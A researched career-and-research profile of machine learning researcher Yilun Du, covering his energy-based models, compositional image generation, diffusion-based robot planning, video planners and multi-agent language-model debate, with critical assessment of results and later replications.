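# Yilun Du: career and research from MIT and OpenAI to Harvard's Kempner Institute

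## Undergraduate study at MIT and first research at OpenAI and Facebook (to 2020)

Yilun Du is a machine learning researcher who works on generative models, which learn patterns from examples and produce new examples like them. He also works on using these models to help robots and other agents plan. He is an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard and an investigator at its Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence, according to the institute's *Yilun Du* page. He studied at MIT and did his first research at OpenAI and Facebook.

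Du's earliest public record is two gold medals at the International Biology Olympiad. He won the first in Bali in July 2014 as a pupil at Pullman High School in Washington State, according to Purdue University's *Team USA attains three gold medals, one silver medal* (2014). He won the second in Aarhus, Denmark, a year later, according to the Center for Excellence in Education's *U.S. Flag Waves Proudly With Gold Medal Wins* (2015). Nearly 10,500 American students entered the national contest each year for four places on the team.

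Du then took a bachelor's degree at MIT. The biography on his website gives no years for it, though the dates of the Olympiads make autumn 2015 the earliest likely start. It also lists an undated research fellowship at OpenAI. In *Research Overview*, Du dates the start of his work on energy-based models to mid 2018, and *Implicit Generation and Generalization with Energy-Based Models*, a workshop paper with Igor Mordatch from the end of that year, gives OpenAI as his affiliation. These dates fit the first cohort of OpenAI Fellows, which Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, described as six people, some from fields such as theoretical physics and bioengineering, who each spent six months in an OpenAI research team. Mordatch has written papers with Du ever since. Du was also an intern and visiting researcher at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). The biography doesn't date this work either,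 but a paper from it appeared in April 2020.

### Energy and the missing constant

When Du started, most people generating images with neural networks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. GANs produced sharp images, but the two networks could fall out of balance during training, and the trained model often left out whole kinds of images found in the data.

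An energy-based model needs only one network. It takes an image $x$ and returns a single number, the energy $E(x)$, which should be low for realistic images and high for everything else. The energy then fixes a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx$$

An image whose energy is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The normalising constant $Z$ makes all the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means adding up $e^{-E(x)}$ over every possible image. For a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels in each of three colours, there are about $10^{7398}$ possibilities.

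Nobody needs $Z$ to say which of two images is more probable, because it cancels. Training is another matter. If the procedure only pushed down the energy of real images, the network could give everything a low energy and learn nothing. The quantity to minimise is $-\log p(x)$, which equals $E(x) + \log Z$, and its gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{model}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)]$$

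This formula subtracts the average over images drawn from the model's distribution from the average over real images. $Z$ no longer appears, but every update now needs samples from the model, and drawing samples from an arbitrary energy function over thousands of dimensions is also hard. Older methods changed one variable at a time or proposed random moves, and they were far too slow on images.

### The 2019 paper, step by step

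Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, drew their samples with Langevin dynamics. A chain of steps starts from an image of pure random noise. Each step moves the image a little towards lower energy and adds some fresh noise:

$$x' = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}\nabla_x E(x) + \omega, \qquad \omega \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets both the size of the step and the variance of the noise. For example, the one-dimensional energy $E = x^2/2$ has gradient $x$. Starting from $x = 4$ with $\lambda = 0.5$, the step subtracts $0.25 \times 4 = 1$ to reach 3, then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7. After many steps, $x$ fluctuates around zero. Without the noise, it would settle at the minimum and every sample would be the same.

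The correct distribution for this energy is a bell curve with variance 1. The chain settles at a variance of 1.14 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1.03 with $\lambda = 0.1$, so its distribution becomes exact only as the step size approaches zero and the number of steps grows without limit. Du and Mordatch ran a fixed number of steps and accepted the resulting error.

Each training update takes a batch of real images, runs Langevin chains to generate samples, and adjusts the weights to lower the energy of the real images and raise that of the samples. If the model assigns low energy to a region with no real images, chains tend to end up there, and the update raises the energy of that region. The update treats the samples as fixed and does not backpropagate through the steps that generated them.

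Chains that start from noise need many steps, and training needs new samples at every update. To save computation, Du and Mordatch kept past samples in a replay buffer and started 95% of chains from a stored sample and 5% from fresh noise. A stored sample resumes where it stopped, so over training it goes through many more steps than would be practical in a single update. On handwritten digits, an older method that keeps a persistent set of chains running gave significantly worse likelihoods than the buffer. Du and Mordatch also kept sampling stable by limiting how sharply the energy could change between nearby images and mildly penalizing very large energies.

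In practice, they set the noise level separately from the step size. With little noise, the chains converged on a small set of good images, while more noise kept them moving among varied images of lower quality.

### What the models could do

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and two measures of image quality. The Inception score is higher for recognisable and varied images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Without class labels, a single model had an Inception score of 6.02 and an FID of 40.58. Sampling jointly from the last ten saved versions of the model improved these to 6.78 and 38.2. PixelCNN, which generates an image pixel by pixel, scored 4.60 and 65.93, while the best GAN in the comparison scored 8.22 and 21.7.

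The energy-based models beat the other models that assign probabilities to images but fell well short of the best GAN. The abstract describes them as nearing the performance of contemporary GANs. For the version with class labels, that description is fair on Inception score (8.30 against 8.59) but generous on FID (37.9 against 25.5).

Du and Mordatch tested whether a model trained on CIFAR-10 would give low probability to other kinds of images. Rival models had done badly at this, often giving photographs of house numbers higher probability than the photographs they had trained on. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random CIFAR-10 test image as more probable than a random outside image, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over five sets of outside images, the energy-based model scored 0.62, while the probability-based models PixelCNN++ and Glow scored 0.47 and 0.42. On house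 numbers it scored 0.63, and the other two scored 0.32 and 0.24. But it did worse than guessing on textures (0.48) and on images of a single colour (0.30).

Du and Mordatch also tested their model against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool a classifier. To use the model as a classifier, they computed an image's energy under each of the ten classes and chose the class with the lowest. This classified only 49.6% of images correctly, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary classifier in their 2018 workshop paper. But the model's accuracy held up well under attack, helped by ten Langevin steps that partly cleaned the image before classification. For attacks that could shift each pixel value by more than 13 levels, it outperformed a leading network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Implicit generation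 and generalization methods for energy-based models* (2019), reported this result without stating the condition on attack size.

A smaller experiment was closer to Du's later work. He and Mordatch trained models on the movements of a simulated robot hand turning a cube, then had each model predict many steps ahead from its own predictions. The energy-based model's average distance from the true distribution of movements was 5.96, compared with 33.28 for an ordinary feedforward network. The feedforward network soon stopped predicting any movement, while the energy-based model produced several plausible futures. They also showed that adding two models' energies combines what the models have learned, the idea on which Du built his doctorate.

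Du and Mordatch could not estimate $Z$ precisely for CIFAR-10. After two days and more than 300,000 sampling chains, their upper and lower estimates were still far apart.

### Did this lead to diffusion models?

Diffusion models have since become the standard way to generate images, and Du claims a role in their origin. A diffusion model turns random noise into an example, such as an image, by removing the noise in many small steps. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), training mixes noise into a real image at one of 1,000 levels, and the network learns to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise and goes through the levels in reverse, each time subtracting some of the predicted noise and adding a little noise back.

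The link to energy is the score, the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises its probability fastest, written $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. In an energy-based model the score is $-\nabla_x E(x)$, because $Z$ does not depend on $x$. Langevin dynamics requires only the score, so a network can learn the score directly, without an energy. Song and Ermon (2019) did this in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*. They added noise of several strengths to the data, trained one network to estimate the score at every strength, and sampled with Langevin steps, from the heaviest noise to the lightest.

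Du writes on his website that some of his early work "led to the development of diffusion models in 2020". In his research statement, he writes that score-based models adopted the Langevin sampling of the 2019 paper but replaced its training objective with another standard one, denoising score matching, and that this led to modern diffusion models.

OpenAI published its post in March 2019, and Song and Ermon's paper followed in July. The two methods are also similar, since both begin with noise and follow a learned gradient to an image. Most of the underlying ideas are older, however. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015. Aapo Hyvärinen had proposed score matching a decade before that, and Pascal Vincent published the denoising version in 2011. Du and Mordatch cite earlier studies of Langevin sampling for energy-based models by Yee Whye Teh and colleagues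 from 2003 and Jifeng Dai and colleagues from 2014.

The later papers credit Du and Mordatch's 2019 paper with only modest influence. Song and Ermon cite it, along with two other works, for the practical shortcut of omitting the correction that Langevin sampling strictly needs when the steps are finite. They credit simulated annealing, an old optimisation technique, for the idea of going from heavy noise to light. They say they did not take their score from an energy function because that would have required extra computation. Ho and colleagues describe the 2019 paper as an advance that produced images comparable to those of GANs, and they include its benchmark scores in their comparisons. Their method builds on the 2015 diffusion models and on Song and Ermon. The background in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) likewise runs from Vincent's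 objective to Song and Ermon's sampler.

What separates the methods most is the training. Du and Mordatch had to run Langevin chains throughout it. Denoising score matching needs no samples from the model until training is over. Image quality on CIFAR-10 without class labels rose quickly after the change, though network design improved as well:

| Work | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
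|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch, 2019 (ten saved versions) | 6.78 | 38.2 |
| Song and Ermon, 2019 | 8.87 | 25.32 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2020 | 9.46 | 3.17 |

"Led to" is therefore too strong. Just before the field adopted this approach, Du and Mordatch helped to show that starting from noise and taking gradient steps through a deep network could produce respectable images. That may well have encouraged Song and Ermon, but they do not say so in their paper.

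Du's most recent writing on the subject, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), fits this narrower reading. The tutorial, which he wrote with Bo Dai of Georgia Tech, presents the 2019 style of training as one method among several and attributes its heavy computation to the need for model samples at every update. It traces score-based diffusion models to denoising score matching, then interprets them as energy-based models with a different energy at each noise level. The energy-based description of generative models has done well, although methods that need less computation have largely replaced the 2019 training procedure. Du has an obvious stake in that description, and it is looser than it sounds because many diffusion networks output a score directly, which is not guaranteed to be the gradient of any energy.

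### Proteins at Facebook

Du's MIT master's thesis, *Online optimization with energy based models* (2020), brought this early work together under one procedure, learning an energy function and then searching for a configuration with low energy. He applied it to images, plans of action and proteins, where "energy" also has its ordinary physical meaning.

In *Energy-Based Models for Atomic-Resolution Protein Conformations*, a paper from Facebook, Du, Meier and colleagues (2020) tried to predict the positions of a protein's side chains. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each with a side group of atoms that can rotate into several positions. In the test, the position of one side chain is hidden and must be predicted from the atoms around it. The network assigns an energy to each candidate position and predicts the one with the lowest energy.

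Du and his co-authors compared their network with Rosetta, a widely used energy function that researchers had built from physical principles and tuned over decades. They gave the network no physical formulas and trained it only on protein structures that crystallographers had worked out. The network came close to Rosetta's accuracy.

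## Doctoral research at MIT: combining simple models into complex ones (2020–2024)

Du stayed at MIT for his doctorate and kept the three advisers of his master's thesis. Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez work on robot planning, which covers both the steps of a task and the movements that carry them out. Joshua Tenenbaum studies human cognition, including how people learn a new concept from a few examples. Du's papers draw on both fields. Many open with the human ability to build new ideas from old ones, and many test their methods on robot tasks. His most frequent co-authors were Shuang Li and Antonio Torralba at MIT, Nan Liu at the University of Illinois, and Igor Mordatch, who had moved from OpenAI to Google. He held a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation.

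In *Yilun Du, MIT* (2021), a podcast interview by the AI company Imbue, he said that none of his work was really about record scores. He wanted a method that "can do something that prior methods can't do". He also argued that modularity helps a system generalise. For example, an agent trained on a 5-by-5 grid will fail on a 10-by-10 grid because the whole input is unfamiliar, but if the agent has learned to deal with small local pieces, the larger grid only contains more of them.

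Du's master's thesis of May 2020 included work on combining image models through logical operations. His doctoral thesis, *Learning Generalizable Systems by Learning Composable Energy Landscapes* (Du, 2025), made combining models its main subject and extended the approach to planning and science. MIT's library dates the doctoral thesis February 2025, but Du had announced his defence on his website by December 2024.

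### AND, OR and NOT

Du set out the basic rules for combining models in a paper he led at the start of his doctorate. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) trained a separate energy-based model for each concept, such as "smiling" or "black hair", and combined the models only when generating images. Each model's probability is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so adding two models' energies multiplies their probabilities. The product is high only where both models give a reasonable probability, so adding energies works as AND. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed multiplying models in this way two decades earlier, under the name "product of experts".

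Take $E_1 = x^2/2$, a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and $E_2 = (x-2)^2/2$, the same curve centred on 2. Their sum is

$$E_1 + E_2 = \frac{x^2 + (x-2)^2}{2} = (x-1)^2 + 1$$

The constant 1 disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The result is a bell curve centred on 1 with variance 1/2, narrower than either original because $x$ now has to be probable under both models. Sampling needs no new training because Langevin dynamics, the sampler from the 2019 paper, follows the gradient of the summed energy.

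| Operation | Combined energy | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AND 2 | $E_1 + E_2$ | Centre 1, variance 1/2 |
| 1 OR 2 | $-\log(e^{-E_1} + e^{-E_2})$ | Centre 1, variance 2 |
| 2 AND NOT 1 | $E_2 - \alpha E_1$, with $\alpha = 1/2$ | Centre 4, variance 2 |

OR adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The rule in the table assumes that both models have the same normalising constant $Z$, which is true in this example but not in general. Adding 3 to one model's energy function changes nothing when that model is used alone, but it cuts the model's weight in an OR by a factor of about 20. Du and his co-authors estimated the constants of their models and found them similar.

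NOT pushes samples away from a concept, here from 0 towards 4. It needs a second concept to hold the samples in place, because with $-\alpha E_1$ alone the energy falls without limit as $x$ moves away from zero, so no valid distribution exists. On images, the result was chaotic texture that was "not red" but useless. Even with a second concept, $\alpha$ must be small enough. At $\alpha = 1$, the example's energy becomes $2 - 2x$, which also falls without limit as $x$ grows. Du and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$.

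They tested the rules on rendered scenes, using one model for an object's position and another for its colour, and a classifier checked the images. When joined by AND, the models got the position right in 80% of images and the colour right in 81%, compared with 15% and 34% for an earlier method. When two positions were joined by OR, the object appeared at one in 43% of images and at the other in 41%. When the models were given a position and four colours to exclude, they produced the fifth colour in 98% of images.

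### When new combinations work

The training data must cover each concept but need not cover every combination of concepts. In *Research Statement*, Du gives the example of combining nine single-object models to generate scenes with nine objects when the training scenes have five. He adds that what each component model handles must still resemble its own training data.

AND returns an answer even when the two requests contradict each other. If the second bell curve in the example above is centred on 10 instead of 2, the sum becomes $(x-5)^2 + 25$. This is again a curve with variance 1/2, now centred on 5. But 5 is five standard deviations from the centre of each original curve, where neither model would have had any data. Only the constant 25 reflects the conflict, and constants don't affect sampling.

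The AND rule has a different problem with concepts that affect each other. It treats them as independent once the image is fixed, so it cannot represent how a shape changes the way a colour should look. New combinations are more reliable when the parts sit side by side, as separate objects do, than when they must merge into one thing.

### From energies to diffusion models

By 2022 diffusion models had replaced energy-based models for making images, so Du and his co-authors carried the rules over. The noise that a diffusion network predicts is the score up to a negative scale factor, so adding energies should correspond to adding noise predictions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, a paper on which Liu, Li and Du were equal first authors, combined them as

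$$\hat\epsilon(x) = \epsilon(x) + \sum_i w_i\,[\epsilon(x \mid c_i) - \epsilon(x)]$$

Here $\epsilon(x)$ is the noise predicted without any description, $\epsilon(x \mid c_i)$ is the noise predicted for description $c_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that description. The subtraction in each bracket isolates what one description adds. Without it, every extra description would add the general look of a realistic image again. With a single description, the formula reduces to classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make diffusion models follow a prompt.

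The main test used simple rendered scenes. Each training image had up to five objects and a label for the position of just one. Liu and her co-authors then asked for one, two or three positions at once and counted an image as correct only if a classifier found every requested object. The older energy-based method is the best rival in each row:

| Request | Diffusion, correct | Energy-based, correct |
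|---|---|---|
| One position | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Two positions | 59.2% | 28.2% |
| Three positions | 31.4% | 7.3% |
| One relation | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Two relations | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| Three relations | 2.8% | 4.3% |

The relations were phrases such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". The energy-based model, from a 2021 paper by the same three lead authors, was more accurate on these phrases, but its images looked much less realistic. Neither method could reliably satisfy three relations at once.

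Liu and colleagues also split long prompts for GLIDE, an existing text-to-image model, into short ones joined by AND. The resulting images included details that GLIDE missed when given the full prompt, such as bungalows over the water. But the method sometimes failed in ways consistent with the limits above. A request for a bear in a red forest produced a red bear, and a request for one object with the shape of a bird and the colours of a flower was unsuccessful.

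The "several models" in these tests were one network given different descriptions. Liu and her co-authors had little success combining diffusion models trained on different datasets, although this had worked with energy-based models. This limitation matters because Du's larger argument is about combining models that were trained separately. The technique was still widely adopted in the Stable Diffusion WebUI, a popular image-generation program, according to Du.

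### The 2023 correction

*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan et al., 2023), which Du led with seven co-authors at Google DeepMind, explained why adding the scores does not sample from the intended product. A diffusion model needs the score at every noise level, but adding noise to the product of two distributions gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying them.

The product of the bell curves from earlier has variance 1/2, so adding noise of variance 1 should give a curve of variance 1.5. Adding that noise to each original curve first gives both variance 2, and their product then has variance 1. The two results match only when the noise is zero. Ordinary diffusion sampling moves from one noise level to the next on the assumption that the levels differ by added noise. Summed scores break this assumption at every level except the last, so the samples drift away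 from the target.

The repair keeps the summed scores and changes the sampler. At each noise level, the new sampler runs several extra steps of Langevin dynamics or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a related method that gives each sample momentum. These steps need only the score at the current level, so it doesn't matter how that level relates to the next. As the noise falls to zero, the distributions approach the correct product.

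A further improvement is to check each proposed step and sometimes reject it, which removes the error from finite step sizes. The check compares probabilities, which requires an energy, so Du and his co-authors trained diffusion networks that compute an energy and take its gradient. An energy also makes it possible to combine models with OR, which a score alone does not allow.

They tested this by asking for several cubes at specified positions. The models were new, so the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2022.

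| Method | 1 cube | 3 cubes | 5 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed scores, ordinary sampling | 70.8% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Summed scores, extra steps | 79.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Energy network, extra steps with checks | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

The gain was far larger when a classifier steered an image model towards a chosen class. Ordinary sampling produced the right class 18.6% of the time, extra steps raised this to 89.9%, and the energy network with checks reached 94.6%. On two-dimensional test problems, ordinary sampling still did much worse than the repair even with enough added noise levels to match its computation, so the benefit does not come from computation alone.

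Du and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the sampler, not the model. Their results mostly support this, but with five cubes the extra steps alone raised accuracy by only five percentage points, and even the best method got more than a quarter of images wrong. The extra steps can also make generation five times slower, and computing an energy doubles the memory and computation on top of that.

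### Diffuser: planning by removing noise

Du applied the same idea to choosing actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. One common approach trains a model to predict the next state of the world, then searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will go well. The search tends to exploit the model's mistakes, producing a plan that has excellent predicted results but fails in practice.

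*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) removed the separate search. Du and Berkeley's Michael Janner were equal first authors, and Tenenbaum and Sergey Levine, also of Berkeley, were co-authors. Their system, Diffuser, treats a whole trajectory like an image, as a grid in which each column holds the state and action at one moment. A diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories turns a grid of noise into a plan, working on all the moments at once.

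To steer the plan, Janner and his co-authors multiplied two terms:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is high when trajectory $\tau$ is realistic, and $h(\tau)$ is high when it is desirable, so this is the AND rule again. When the aim is to earn a reward, a second network predicts the total reward of a partly noisy plan, and each denoising step shifts the plan to raise this prediction. The agent takes the first action of the finished plan and then plans again. When the aim is to reach a fixed destination, the procedure writes the start and the destination into the grid after every denoising step, and the model fills in the rest. One trained model can therefore plan for many goals.

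Each denoising step in Diffuser adjusts each moment of a path based only on the moments near it, so the model can join pieces of its training paths into new routes. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones.

| Task | Diffuser | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 |
| Maze, changing goals | 129.4 | 21.5 |
| Stacking blocks | 54.4 | 8.1 |
| Simulated walking and running | 77.5 | 78.9 |

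In the mazes, a score of 100 matches a reference expert. With a fixed goal, the best competing method was IQL, which learns from recorded data without a model of the world. IQL had to infer the goal from the rewards in the data, while Diffuser received it directly. With changing goals, the best competing method was a planner that used the maze's exact physics but searched by random variation. For the blocks, a score of 100 means perfect stacking, and the 10,000 training demonstrations came from a planner that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez helped write.

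On the standard benchmark, shown in the last row, Diffuser only matched existing methods. It did better on long plans and new goals, the kind of result Du had said he cared about. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary prediction model inside a conventional search, it did no better than random. Planning was also slow, although starting from the previous plan cut the denoising steps to a tenth with little loss in performance.

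*Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a review, lists Diffuser as the first paper to plan with a diffusion model. Better methods soon followed, including some by Du and his collaborators. Decision Diffuser, on which Du was one of three equal first authors, gives its network the desired outcome as an input. *SkillDiffuser* (2023) adopts this approach to avoid training a separate reward model, which is hard for complex tasks. Diffusion Policy, led by Cheng Chi with Du as a co-author, extended the denoising of action sequences to real robots.

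### Plans as video

A Diffuser model is specific to one robot because its grid lists that robot's states and actions. Video doesn't depend on a particular robot's states and actions, and it is plentiful online. In *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023), Du, Mengjiao (Sherry) Yang and colleagues used video as the plan. Du and Yang were equal first authors, and both had a Google DeepMind affiliation.

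Their system, UniPi, takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put a red block right of a cyan block". A diffusion model generates a sparse series of future frames and then fills in the frames between them. A small separate network, the only part that has to be specific to the robot, infers which action would lead from each frame to the next.

The first tests were in simulation, where a robot arm had to paint blocks and place them. On instructions absent from training, UniPi completed 60.1% of direct placements and 46.1% of placements relative to another block, compared with at most 13.2% and 9.6% for the other methods tested. Those methods included networks that imitate demonstrations and a version of Diffuser that generates actions from an image. After training on ten other tasks, UniPi succeeded in 51.6%, 75.5% and 45.7% of attempts at three new ones, and no other method exceeded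 21.7% on any of them.

The evidence from real scenes was weaker. Du and colleagues trained UniPi on 14 million captioned videos and many more captioned images from the internet, then on about 5,800 robot videos. Training on the internet data first raised the success rate from 72.6% to 77.1%, but a classifier judged success from the last frame of the generated video, and no robot carried out the plan. A highly realistic video could take a minute to generate.

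UniPi also performed poorly on long tasks, which led to a follow-up with Du as sole first author, *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The method combines a video model with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The vision-language model proposes several next steps in words, and the video model generates several possible outcomes for each. The vision-language model then estimates how many steps remain after each outcome, and the search continues from the one with the fewest.

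A simulated robot had three tasks of around 1,500 movements each. The combined system grouped blocks by colour in 92% of trials, compared with 26% for RT-2, a Google model that outputs robot actions directly, and 4% for UniPi. It moved all the blocks to one area in 64% of trials, compared with 22% for the best rival, but arranged them in a line in only 16%. The share of video plans that correctly showed a line rose from 4% with no search to 56% with the widest search.

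Search also brought back the problem that Diffuser had avoided. The planner tended to choose videos in which a block teleported to the right place, because they appeared to show fast progress. Du and colleagues discarded any video whose estimated progress was suspiciously large, but objects still sometimes appeared from nowhere.

Newer systems have overtaken both planners. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) cites UniPi alongside successors such as DreamGen, which uses generated video as training data for robots, and Cosmos Policy, which fine-tunes a video model to output actions directly. The idea of controlling robots with video models has lasted better than UniPi's particular design, and Du returned to that idea in his later work.

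### Awards

*Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (2023), with Sherry Yang as first author and Du as second, won the best-known award of these years. It presents UniSim, a model that generates video of what happens after an action, which a user can give as text or robot controls. Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, in *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, named the paper one of five winners at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and called it "an engineering feat" for bringing together varied data. UniSim had clear faults as a simulator. When the instruction was for a tabletop robot to wash its hands, the model could turn the table into a sink, and an apple put in a drawer could vanish once the action was no longer in the model's short memory.

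The 2021 paper on relations between objects, with Liu, Li and Du as equal first authors, won an outstanding paper award at a NeurIPS workshop on controllable generative modelling. A 2023 paper on how robots can keep track of objects, led by Jiahui Fu with Du as second author, also won an outstanding paper award at a robotics workshop.

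## Debate between language models and the Safe Generative AI workshop (2023–2024)

In 2023 Du extended his idea of combining models to language models such as ChatGPT. Adding energies or scores requires numbers from inside each model, but companies that sell access to language models often return only text. Du instead had the models read each other's answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2024) named this procedure multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which they first posted in May 2023 and presented the following year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

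### How a debate works

The method uses several copies of one language model, called agents. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then shows it the other agents' answers and reasoning and asks for an updated answer. This step can repeat for several rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the method uses the majority answer.

In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent found this at once, while the other arrived at 225 by trial and error. After reading the correct solution, the second agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the third round.

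Most of the tests used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with three agents and two rounds. The agents' independent answers count as the first round, so a debate takes six calls to the model. Du and colleagues therefore compared debate with a majority vote among six independent answers.

| Task | One answer | Vote of six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
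| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Good chess moves (score from a chess program) | 91.4 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | – | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 67.0% | 71.1% |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3% | 36.0% | 45.2% |

Debate had the best score on every task. The biographies have no voting score because there is no obvious way to take a vote among whole texts. Asking a single agent to check its own answer helped on some tasks but lowered the score on exam questions to 57.7%.

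Debate's leads over voting on the school maths and exam tests are uncertain, because each test had only 100 questions and the standard errors were about as large as the leads. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results on three separate sets of school problems, where debate averaged 83.3% and voting 77.7%. On arithmetic, voting scored only 69.0% in the first version of the paper (2023), and its higher score in the later version roughly halved debate's lead.

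The agents usually ended in agreement, though not always on the right answer. Du and colleagues called them "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. When they used a small Llama model, agents with this training reached full consensus on exam questions, compared with 74.3% for agents without it.

### Does debate beat voting at the same cost?

The main objection to debate is that much of its gain may come from sampling more answers. If a model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake, the most common answer in a large sample will usually be correct, even if the agents never read each other's answers.

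Du and colleagues anticipated this. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, write that Du's paper did not control for equal computation, but the appendix to Du's paper explains that it matched six calls against six. Du and colleagues also compared a two-round debate among ten agents, which takes 20 calls, with a vote of 50. Debate won by four points on each of three tasks. They also found cases where every agent began with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one, which voting cannot do.

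Later tests on more models and questions have mostly failed to reproduce debate's lead. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods, including Du's, on nine benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat Du's method on six of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible. Some of that gap may come from prompts. The voting runs used an instruction to think step by step, while each debate method ran on its original code. The step-by-step instruction alone raised a single model's MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7%.

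Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared final answers after a debate with a simple vote on the agents' first answers. Voting did better on average even though it took a third as many calls. They also offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief is a set of counts, with 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears one answer from a peer with the same belief and adds 1 to that answer's count. Its chance of being right becomes 7/11 with probability 0.6, or 6/11 with probability 0.4:

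$$0.6 \times \tfrac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

Choi and his co-authors proved that their model of debate is a martingale, meaning that on average nothing changes, however many rounds the debate lasts.

The proof assumes that agents only count answers and can't recognise a better argument, but Du thought debate added the ability to recognise one. His results give some reason to doubt the assumption. When agents saw only each other's final answers, debate scored 63.0% on exam questions, no better than a single agent. When they also saw each other's reasoning, it scored 71.1%.

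Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the most thorough test of Du's exact procedure in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using 23 small open-weight models. They compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points wherever a task left room for improvement, but it tied with voting on three tasks and lost to it on the fourth. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as voting, because agents must read each other's answers. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

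Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that had made debate look worse than it was. Long transcripts overflowed the models' context windows without warning, and fixing this turned a deficit of 1.8 points into a tie. Earlier negative results may have the same problem.

*MADIAVE* (2025) reports a small win for debate, in a task where GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that were only implied. The table gives average accuracy for the three studies that report one:

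| Study | Models | Calls, debate and vote | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 15 and 5 | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 and 5 | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 small models | 9 and 9 | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| *MADIAVE* | GPT-4o | 10 and 10 | 87.9% | 86.7% |

Debate and voting therefore perform about equally well with the same compute, but debate seems to correct different mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested a variant with two agents and a moderator on two small models. It was the best method in only one of four comparisons, but on hard multi-step questions, always picking whichever method was right would have gained about 14 points. In about two thirds of the questions that debate corrected, every vote had gone to the same wrong answer. Nobody has yet found a way to predict which questions debate will correct without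 using a lot of compute.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debating agents often dropped correct answers to join a mistaken majority. In their tests on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, debate was never more accurate than having each agent correct itself alone, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

### Du's follow-ups: training and checking

Du told MIT News that models could also train on the results of their own debates, "reducing reliance on human feedback" (*Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models*, 2023).

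In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a language model on answers from their own debates. Three copies debated 500 questions, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct instead of using an answer key. Each copy then trained only on its own first answers that matched the majority. A second set of copies, the critics, trained on revised answers, including cases where a copy had started wrong and corrected itself. The researchers gave each copy different training data to keep them all from converging on one way of reasoning.

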